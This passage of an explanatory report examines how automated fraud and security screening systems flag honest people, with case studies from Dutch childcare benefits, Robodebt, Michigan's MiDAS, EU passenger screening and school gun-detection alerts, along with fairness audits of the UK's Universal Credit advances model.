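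It also excludes people in Northern Ireland whose recorded journey was to the Republic of Ireland. This exclusion would not cover a trip like Maria's, because her recorded journey was to Italy and HMRC has included such journeys again since April. A payroll check might clear her if she worked for an employer, but not if she were self-employed or lived on benefits. In the first rollout, payroll checks cleared only 38% of the people who proved to be eligible.

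By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries, so the pace had risen well above 100 a week. It has since made the checks part of its ordinary work. Marks reports that almost half of the about 650 cases closed by then were ineligible. That rate could still rise, because in the first rollout HMRC closed most of the eligible cases early. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announces a parliamentary inquiry into the scheme. The inquiry took written evidence until 3 July.

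Marks also expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million forecast for the first five years. HMRC is considering searching a longer period for absences to make up some of the shortfall. It proposes to exclude absences from before a claim began and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same risk. Neither safeguard would help a self-employed parent whose airline record is missing a flight home from several years ago and who may no longer have the boarding pass.

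## What went wrong in other benefit and tax fraud systems?

HMRC could at least repay families whose child benefit it had wrongly stopped. Other agencies have demanded years of payments back from honest people, added fines, and taken the money from their wages. A flag alone can do harm, for example by delaying a payment or prompting an inspector's visit. But in several countries the worst harm came from the rule the agency applied after the flag, which could also ruin people who had made only a small mistake.

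### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents an allowance towards the cost of registered childcare, covering a larger share for those with lower incomes. About 583,000 households received it when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the tax office's benefits branch. The branch used a risk model to choose which applications staff would check by hand.

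According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, one of the model's indicators used the applicant's nationality from at least March 2016 to October 2018. A ministerial letter published on Officiële Bekendmakingen describes a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch nationality and another for the age of the applicant's citizen service number. Immigrants get this number after they arrive, so a recent number in an adult's file would have remained a proxy for migration even if nationality had been deleted from the model.

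The model also tended to select parents with low incomes. Their allowances are larger, so a mistake costs the state more. That is a reason to check their applications, but not evidence of dishonesty. Honest parents received higher scores because they worked for low pay or lived in the Netherlands with a foreign passport.

The AP fined the finance minister €2.75 million in 2021. It objected to the nationality indicator and to the branch keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until June 2020 without a legal basis. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) quotes the AP's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, as saying that the tax office at first denied having such records. The government did not contest the findings. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister recalled having endorsed the AP's conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën,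 2021).

Biased selection explains only part of the affair. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that thousands of families lost their benefits between 2004 and 2019, a much longer period than the AP found the model to have used nationality. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency.

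A repayment rule turned these checks into a disaster. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill, and for years the tax office held that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share was entitled to nothing. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the state covers 90%. She has to pay €1,000 but can prove only €700. If the tax office had based her allowance on the €9,700 of costs she could prove, she would have had to repay €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she had to repay the full €9,000.

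The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Some families had to repay everything because they had failed to sign a form, according to Dutch News, and some had to sell their homes after the authorities refused them debt restructuring. The rule meant that even a correct flag over a missing €300 could bankrupt a family. Without it, a wrong flag would usually have led to a request for receipts.

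The affair brought down Mark Rutte's cabinet in January 2021. By December that year, about 15,000 people had received €30,000 each in compensation, and thousands more were waiting for a decision. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### Student grants and the distance to the parents' home

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. The education agency, DUO, has to find students who claim the larger grant but still live with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the scoring rule DUO used between 2012 and 2023, which involved no machine learning. The rule gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and students living close to their parents.

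Both fraudulent and honest students may register at an address close to their parents' home. A student who only pretends to have moved out may register at her uncle's flat around the corner, but an honest student may really live there because it is cheap and near her college. Distance from the parents' home is also a proxy for migration background, because students with a non-European migration background tend to live closer to their parents. An audit found that DUO's algorithm was twice as likely to label these students high-risk as students of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

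DUO could not show that its three criteria were good evidence of fraud. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises the AP's finding that DUO had chosen them from "experience and common sense", without objective justification. DUO could have visited a control group of randomly chosen students to check whether students living near their parents broke the rules more often.

Employees then added to the bias when they chose which students to visit at home. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that they considered the distance to the parents' house and whether the student lived in student housing. Both criteria affected students with a migration background more, although neither referred to migration. *DUO CUB*, a project page from the non-profit group Algorithm Audit, reports bias in both the risk profile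 and the checks as a whole.

About 98% of the students in court cases over the grant had a migration background, according to Cursor's *SP calls for DUO checks to be paused*. DUO checked students with a migration background more often, so this figure does not show that they cheated more often.

More than 350,000 students received a risk score, according to a footnote in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, but DUO selected and checked only about 21,500 between 2013 and 2022. The smaller number is a better measure of the burden, because students with low scores probably never knew they had been scored. An inspector visited the homes of those selected. If the inspector decided that a student lived with her parents, DUO could reclaim part of her grant and fine her.

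The Dutch education minister apologised in March 2024. That October, a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory check was invalid, a ruling that could help even students who had broken the rules. In November the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each.

### How Robodebt created debts by averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. A gap between the two can mean that someone hid earnings. But benefit recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office supplied a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight:

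apparent debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (payment received − payment due on annual income / 26)

This gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year. Suppose instead that a student claims benefit from July to December and starts her first job in January. Australia's tax year runs from July to June, so it covers both periods. Assume for simplicity that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400.

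| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $200 | None claimed |

The scheme would calculate that she had been overpaid $300 in each of 13 fortnights and owed $3,900. She had reported all her income correctly, and her tax record was also correct. The debt came entirely from spreading her salary over months when she had no job.

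Under robodebt, the honest behaviour that looked suspicious was having an irregular income. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the royal commission on the scheme, highlights people without standard full-time hours, and students, because the academic year and the tax year do not match. Averaging also conflicted with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

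*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, roughly $4,000 each. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Averaging could not establish how much these people owed, so their debts were calculated unlawfully. The 433,000 is not a count of honest people, though, because some may really have underreported their income.

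A discrepancy would have been a good reason to ask someone about her payslips. But the scheme used the averaged figure both to flag people and to calculate what they owed. Recipients had to prove that a debt did not exist, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. That could mean finding payslips from several years earlier. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress. Officials were supposed to exempt or help vulnerable people, but the markers that identified them often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

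Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, yet the government kept using it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but that the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

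### Unemployment claims in Michigan and California

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using an automated system, MiDAS, to decide fraud cases. Claimants later alleged in a federal lawsuit that it spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. They also alleged that it treated an unanswered online questionnaire as evidence of fraud. Honest people who had found work and stopped checking their benefit account could easily miss the questionnaire.

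Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and the error rate at 93%. The percentage needs some explanation, because several figures are in circulation:

- An internal state review of more than 20,000 fraud claims found that 93% were wrong, according to Bridge Magazine. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* specifies that this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed.
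- The state auditor's figure of 92% comes from appeals, in which officials upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal.
- MiDAS and the agency's staff made about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. The state had confirmed that more than 20,000 were false, or at least 40%, before it finished its review.

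None of these is a false positive rate. The 93% implies a hit rate of only 7% for unreviewed findings.

A human check could have stopped many of these accusations, but the system went straight to large fines and penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. The state seized wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. Many could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly. MiDAS looked back six years, so some had to answer for claims from as early as 2007.

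Michigan had reasons to look harder for fraud. Its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor had found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. But when lawyers challenged the fraud accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. The state refunded money it had wrongly taken, and in January 2024 a judge approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people.

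California's agency had a more urgent fraud problem. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim from a temporary federal programme that lacked basic safeguards. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) cites the administration's estimate of about $20 billion in suspicious or confirmed fraud, 94% of it in federal programmes. Around the end of 2020, the agency had a vendor, Pondera, screen nearly 10 million claims. The agency suspended 1.4 million of them, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which questioned how the agency had identified them.

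The features used to flag claims in 2020 are not public in any detail. The California Employment Development Department's *Fraud tools assessment annual report* gives a claimant's mailing address as an example of what the vendor now screens. Dozens of claims from one address can mean a fraud ring, but residents of a shelter or a crowded house also share an address.

The agency told 1.1 million of these claimants to verify their identities. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* reports how far they had got by 18 February 2021:

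| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify | 71,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |
| Started but not finished | 10,000 |

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that more than 600,000 people with legitimate claims went weeks without money before their payments were restored. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, cites an accuracy of 46% in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the vendor. That figure is the share of the 1.1 million who did not verify, so it assumes that all of them were flagged correctly. Some surely were criminals who never meant to reply, but the analyst's office points out that many honest workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond, while others may have given up in frustration. The true accuracy was therefore probably below 46%.

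As in HMRC's first rollout, the harm came from stopping payments before asking any questions. KPBS's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny* (2022) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration credited the software with stopping scammers and wanted to spend tens of millions of dollars to keep it. The analyst's office advised lawmakers to refuse. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud*, the office argued in particular that the automated identity checks the state had since introduced made the screening largely unnecessary.

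### Disputed models in Sweden, France and Denmark

The Dutch, Australian and Michigan governments eventually admitted fault. Agencies elsewhere in Europe have defended their models against journalists and campaigners.

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to score parents who claimed benefits for staying at home with a sick child. In November 2024, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, published an analysis of about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. Among parents who had done nothing wrong, the model was more likely to flag women, people with a foreign background, low earners and those without a degree. A government inspectorate had raised similar concerns in 2018, but the agency disputed the inspectorate's analysis. The agency kept the model's features secret to avoid helping cheats, so outsiders could measure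 the unequal errors but not trace them to a particular behaviour.

In France, more was known about the features the system used than about its errors. Each month, the family benefits agency gave a risk score to households containing about 32 million people. Older versions of the code, which campaigners obtained, raised the score for low income, unemployment and other signs of an insecure life. The agency replied that it was looking for overpayments, most of which are honest mistakes, and that poorer people receive benefits with more complicated rules. This reasonably explains the higher scores, but it also means that a high score is weak evidence of fraud. Fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024.

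Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examined models that Denmark's benefits authority used to find fraud. One was meant to find people who falsely claimed to be single. It treated unusual living arrangements as a sign of this, although an honest couple may live apart because of illness, or several generations may share a house. Another estimated the strength of a person's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The authority said that using citizenship was not processing sensitive personal data, and rejected Amnesty's claim that its system might be a form of social scoring. Amnesty did not have the outcomes for each group, so its report establishes which features the authority used but not how many honest people the authority investigated because of them.

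### South Africa's grant reviews

South Africa's social security agency, SASSA, flagged more than 420,000 of its roughly 19 million grant recipients for review in the 2025/26 financial year. SAnews' *Government targets 350 000 social grant reviews to safeguard system* (2026) reports that over 240,000 reviews were complete and about 160,000 were not. SASSA compares its records with those of banks, credit bureaus and a fraud prevention service, according to Daily Maverick's *Digital Profiteers (Part 3)* (2026).

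The bank checks look for undeclared income, but they cannot distinguish wages from child maintenance, gifts or loans, according to the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank cited in *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says* (Damons, 2026). The article also reports the finance minister's figures, which show that about 292,000 reviews led to some 34,600 cancellations, or 12%. The share of reviews that found fraud must be lower, because someone whose income has risen above the limit has not necessarily deceived anyone. The institute also believes many people lost their grants because they did not complete the review.

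The National Treasury requires SASSA to report every quarter how many grants it has reviewed, suspended or cancelled, and how much it has saved. Wrongly cancelled grants also count as savings, so these reports could make a bad review look like a success.

The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) did not pay August 2026 grants in the normal payment cycle to people it had selected for review, according to *Sassa warns grant review beneficiaries to complete process or risk suspension* (Mashilo, 2026). The government later said it would pay them on 7 August. Others lost payments without warning and queued before dawn to prove their identity, according to allAfrica's *Sassa Grant Reviews Strand Vulnerable South Africans in Systemic Chaos* (2026).

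SASSA denies that it designed the reviews to exclude legitimate recipients. It argues that people's circumstances change, that recipients must report those changes, and that it cannot rely on old information indefinitely (SAnews, *SASSA steps up grant controls*, 2026). These are good reasons to review grants, but not to withhold money during the review.

For the Social Relief of Distress grant, a separate grant for people with almost no income, SASSA checks applicants' bank accounts every month against a limit of R624. If an unemployed man's sister sends him R700 towards a funeral, the transfer puts him over the limit, although he cannot live on it. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria struck down the regulations that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026).

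The government defended the system before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, and the judges reserved their decision. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the government's argument that replacing automated checks with human ones would cause "administrative paralysis", because about 15 million people are on the system. The government acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said those applicants could appeal. *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the campaigners who brought the case put the database error rate at 33% and say 99% of appeals fail. If both figures are right, appeals correct very few of the errors.

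The High Court also ruled that one-off payments and gifts should not count as income. If that part of the judgment is upheld, the man whose sister helped with the funeral would qualify for the grant, but a check of his bank account that cannot tell gifts from income would still flag him.

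## How do airport, border and weapons screening flag harmless people and objects?

An airport can screen passengers for decades without encountering a hijacker, whereas benefit agencies deal with fraud every year. Because terrorists are so rare among passengers, nearly every flag for terrorism is a false positive, however good the system. A missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, so security agencies set low thresholds for flagging and accept that they will check many harmless travellers.

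They also keep their rules secret so that attackers cannot evade them. So a traveller whom officers repeatedly pull aside may not know which part of her journey to explain, whereas a mother who loses her child benefit gets a letter that gives a reason.

### How the EU screens passenger records

When someone books a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which can include the itinerary, contact details, payment method, baggage and travel companions. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit one to two days before departure. The unit's software compares them with databases of wanted people and objects, such as stolen passports. It can also apply rules that describe how past offenders travelled.

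The European Commission (2020) gives examples of these rules in a review of the directive. They check for last-minute bookings, cash payment, travel agencies that traffickers use, luggage that does not suit the length of the stay, and routes that are longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose. All of these are entangled features. Suppose a student in Brussels learns that her grandmother in Lagos has died. If she books a flight for the next morning, takes an expensive detour because the direct flight is full, and packs two large suitcases of gifts for a four-day stay, her booking could look the same as a drug courier's.

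In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and after human review the units passed on 0.11% to the police or other authorities. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment on a Belgian rights group's challenge to the system, states that review found at least five in six of the people matched in 2018 and 2019 to be incorrect matches. The Commission's rounded percentages imply 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019, so "about five in six" would be slightly more accurate.

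The share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong was probably even higher. A match passes the review if, for example, the passenger really is the person on the list or her booking seems to deserve a closer look, but the police may then find nothing. In some countries the police rarely tell the unit what they found, partly for confidentiality, so its staff cannot learn which rules work.

Germany publishes more recent figures. The table combines two German government answers to questions from members of parliament, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

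| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Flags from databases | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Flags from travel patterns | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Passed on after review | 89,982 (42%) | 100,406 (41%) |
| Arrests | 1,525 | 1,556 |

German reviewers therefore rejected about 59% of flags in 2025, lower than the European figure for 2018 and 2019. There was only one arrest for every 159 flags, but that ratio is not a hit rate, because many alerts are requests to locate, observe or check someone rather than arrest them. Another 76,204 of the results passed on in 2025 concerned wanted objects, and the government has no statistics on what the police did about those.

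Travel patterns produced only 2% of the German flags in 2025. Even if reviewers had rejected all of those, databases would still account for 97% of the rejected flags. The Commission's example of a false database match is a passenger who has the same name as someone on a watch list. A date of birth can often distinguish two people with the same name, but nothing in the student's booking would show that she is going to a funeral. The German government does not publish how many pattern flags passed review or led to an arrest, although it had 83 patterns in use in October 2025, one of them for nearly four years.

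### What the court allowed

The Court of Justice upheld the directive in June 2022, but only by reading it narrowly:

- A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and for a limited time. Otherwise it has to choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and have evidence for the choice.
- The software may compare passengers only with databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert. The offences must be terrorism or serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.
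- Staff must set the rules in advance. The court ruled out machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human review.
- A rule with neutral wording is still unlawful if it puts people at a particular disadvantage because of, for example, their ethnic origin or religion.
- Someone must review every match individually, using objective criteria, and may pass on a passenger's details only if there is reasonable suspicion.
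- A traveller must be able to understand how the rules work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The agency may keep the rules themselves from her at that stage, but the judge must be able to examine them. So must she, unless state security is at risk.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also requires rules to consider circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. This limit deals most directly with entangled features. For instance, a rule that flags heavy luggage on short trips could exempt a cycling team that books together and checks in its bicycles.

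The court objected to machine learning because people might be unable to explain why a program had matched someone, which would make the human review and the right to go to court worthless. The ban does not by itself reduce false positives, since the five-in-six error rate came from lists and pre-set rules.

The court accepted that this error rate limited the system's usefulness, but noted that the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. It held that the system's suitability depends on the human review. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by a network of digital rights groups, argues that five wrong matches in six should have been ample proof that the method is unsuitable. The error rate alone cannot settle this. An official examined the travel records of the wrongly matched passengers, but most of them had no encounter with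 police as a result. A stronger test would be what happened to the people whose details the units passed on, but the police feedback on them is missing.

The limit on screening flights within the EU may have little effect. By the end of 2025 Germany was screening every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. The German government says it selected these routes based on its risk assessment.

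### Quiet Skies

In the United States, an unusual travel history could lead to surveillance during a flight. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, ran a programme called Quiet Skies to find risky travellers who were not on a watch list. According to a House Oversight Committee letter (2025), its stated method was to pick people for extra screening by federal air marshals based on their behaviour and travel patterns.

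The TSA kept the exact patterns secret, but honest travellers could have matched them. For example, an aid worker and a foreign fighter might both fly home from southern Turkey after several months near the Syrian border.

In 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, criticised the agency for running Quiet Skies without adequately measuring whether it worked. The department's secretary, Kristi Noem, ended the programme on 5 June 2025. The Washington Examiner quotes her as saying it cost about $200 million a year and had "failed to stop a SINGLE terrorist attack". She also accused the Biden administration of using it against political opponents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called that accusation a lie in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to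 Play Politics* (2025).

Attacks on aircraft are so rare that even an excellent programme could run for years without encountering one, which weakens Noem's point about attacks. The inspector general's criticism is more serious because the TSA could have recorded how often surveillance led to an arrest, a new investigation or nothing.

The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that the TSA added Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband to the list in 2023. The agency removed him after the senator spoke to its head, which few other travellers could have done. Her spokesperson said that she had not known he was under surveillance through the programme.

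### The EU's travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply risk rules to people who can visit Europe without a visa. They will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 before travelling to any of 30 countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

The system is not yet running. Its official website used to give the last quarter of 2026 as the launch date, but The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reports that the EU has removed it. In September 2026 Newland Chase, an immigration consultancy, wrote that most observers expected a launch in 2027, though the Commission had not confirmed that date.

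A unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, writes the rules, which are meant to identify risks of illegal immigration, security threats and high epidemic risks. A board that advises the agency on fundamental rights has warned it about indicators that act as proxies for traits such as race. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the board's examples of prohibited indicators include nationality and the applicant's country and city of residence. The board pointed out that about 80% of people in Detroit are African American, so a rule that treats the city's residents as risky would mostly affect Black travellers, whether or not the system records race.

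ETIAS's rules could flag applicants for the city they live in, even if they have never broken a travel rule. Nobody can measure how many honest applicants the rules will flag until the system starts.

### Hair, turbans and the blue or pink button

Airport body scanners flag anything on a passenger's body that their software does not classify as normal. The TSA adopted them after a man tried to blow up an aircraft in 2009 with plastic explosives hidden in his underwear, which a metal detector would have missed. Mother Jones notes that officers cannot tell from the monitor whether the scanner has found a weapon or a part of the passenger's body.

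The scanner's software compares each passenger's body with a template for their sex. An officer selects the sex before the scan by pressing a blue or pink button, according to Homeland Security Today. Although the scanner measures a transgender woman's body correctly, it may raise an alarm at her groin if the officer presses pink, or at her chest if the officer presses blue, because neither template matches her body.

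Hair and headwear cause a related problem because the scanner may be unable to detect whether they hide an object. ProPublica's *TSA agents say they’re not discriminating against black women* (2019) investigates alarms over Black women's hair and cites a 2014 government report that found more false alarms when passengers wore turbans or wigs. A senior TSA official replied that hair searches were not discriminatory because officers made them only when the machine indicated an object. She added that she was white and had her own hair searched on every trip, but one woman's experience can't show whether the machine raises alarms more often for some people than for others, which was the complaint.

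For its 2022 report *Aviation Security*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, visited four airports. TSA officials at all four said that scanners or other practices could lead to more referrals for additional screening for some passengers. Representatives of seven outside organisations agreed, and named transgender passengers, people with disabilities and wearers of religious headwear. GAO found that the TSA had not assessed how much more often it referred such people, and recommended that it collect the data. The TSA later held focus groups with its officers about searches, but GAO was still waiting for documents showing what new data it had collected.

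The TSA has announced software that does not depend on the passenger's sex and should cause fewer false alarms, according to Security Magazine. It also planned less invasive searches for some passengers who set off the scanner. If the new software works as promised, officers will no longer have to guess a passenger's sex, and the TSA will be able to reduce false alarms without having to ignore larger objects.

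### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

Evolv sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons without stopping people who are carrying ordinary metal objects. In the summer of 2024, New York's police tested them for 30 days at 20 subway stations. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that 118 of the 2,749 scans (4.29%) were false positives.

The scanners detected 12 knives and no guns. If each knife set off a separate alert, about 9% of the 130 alerts were for knives. The police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry (Stars and Stripes, 2024), so it may be that none of the alerts led to a forbidden weapon.

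The trial provides almost no evidence on whether the scanners can detect guns. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a three-in-four chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police could have learned more by sending officers through the scanners with unloaded guns.

Evolv's own claims are a poor substitute for such a test. Fortune (2024) reported accusations that the company had doctored the results of software tests. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of falsely claiming that its scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless personal items. Evolv agreed to a settlement that barred it from making unsupported claims of this kind and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

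### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Other software looks for guns in security camera footage. On a Monday evening in October 2025, student Taki Allen ate Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, according to The Baltimore Banner. They found only the bag. CNN reported that Allen said he had wondered, "was I about to die?"

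The school district's gun detection system, Omnilert, had raised a false alarm, but staff had already corrected it. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published the sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials, one of them with the county police, review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
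| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The company and the district said that the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible for the software, which sent an uncertain image to human reviewers, who rejected it in about two minutes. But the district also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff for information, and the principal acted on an alert that the reviewers had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. The officers then arrived expecting a gun. Police defended their response, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

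Maryland's inspector general for education found that the movement of Allen's hand, not the bag, had set off the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that the inspector general also found no bias and called for more training. However, one false alarm cannot rule out bias, because that would require comparing how often the software flags different groups of students. Local leaders proposed a review of such systems, according to Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*. The article reports that the county's schools had agreed to pay Omnilert $2.6 million and the city's schools had agreed to pay Evolv $5.5 million.

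### Which defences can be tested

Defenders of security screening often argue that a second look is a minor burden compared with a missed attack, which is a good argument when the second look is quick and harmless. If stopping an attack is worth ten million times as much as avoiding a one-minute bag search, a risk of one in ten million is enough to justify the search. The calculation changes when the second look involves armed officers, who could kill someone by mistake, or when the same person has to go through it on every journey. Agencies can test the argument by recording delays, missed flights, searches and repeated flags.

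Deterrence is harder to test. amNewYork reports that New York's police pointed to the absence of shootings at the trial stations, and that the mayor's office said the scanners discouraged people from bringing guns. But a month without a shooting at 20 stations is weak evidence. Someone with a gun could have walked to another station, and the police did not say how many riders had refused a search. The city could have put scanners at randomly chosen stations for much longer than a month, then compared weapons offences in and around those stations with offences at similar stations without scanners. Terrorist attacks are too rare for any city or airport to test deterrence this way.

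Agencies also say that their best successes are secret, but some successes are public. The European Commission describes a passenger, unknown to the police, who was carrying 4 kg of heroin. His booking matched rules that staff had written after arresting other smugglers, so screening travel patterns can help find real criminals. The Commission does not say how many harmless passengers the rules flagged. An inspector with security clearance could count both the criminals caught and the harmless passengers flagged without publishing the rules.

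To check how well they pick out smugglers, customs officers could also search randomly chosen passengers and compare the results. A random group would almost certainly contain no terrorists, so an agency testing its screening for terrorists would have to send people to pose as them. This works well for a body scanner, which either finds the fake bomb or misses it. It works less well for screening based on travel patterns, because the testers have to invent a terrorist's booking and are likely to base it on the patterns the agency already looks for.

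## How can an auditor tell whether false positives fall unfairly?

To compare false positive rates between groups, an auditor has to know which cases the system flagged, which cases were honest, and which group each person belongs to. The agency or company running the system knows which cases were flagged, but it usually learns who was honest only when someone investigates, and it may never have asked about race or religion. The auditor must also choose a measure of fairness, because groups with different rates of actual wrongdoing or default generally cannot be equal on every measure.

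### Hit rates among Universal Credit claimants

An outcome test compares groups by their hit rates, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be fraud, so an auditor needs to know the truth only about flagged cases. A lower hit rate for one group is a warning sign that officials demand less evidence before flagging its members, because weaker cases are less likely to turn out to be fraud.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures that allow such a test. It runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in the first 18 months of online applications. Since 2021, DWP has used a machine-learning model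 to score requests for advances and refer the riskiest to an employee, who approves or declines them.

The table gives the results of DWP's fairness assessment, *UC Advances Model*, for April 2024 to March 2025. All the figures are ratios. For example, the model referred people aged 16 to 24 at 1.67 times the rate of people aged 35 to 44.

| Group | Compared with | Relative referral rate | Relative hit rate |
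|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were only 58% as likely to be correct. The figures for people over 65 are more extreme, but they come from only 0.1% of the cases. That group is also unusual, because people that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from an older benefit.

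Non-UK nationals pass the outcome test, because their relative hit rate of 0.97 is not statistically distinguishable from 1. Yet the model referred them more than twice as often, and a similar share of those referrals were wrong. If h is the hit rate for UK nationals, the ratio of wrongful referrals per request is:

2.27 × (1 − 0.97h) / (1 − h)

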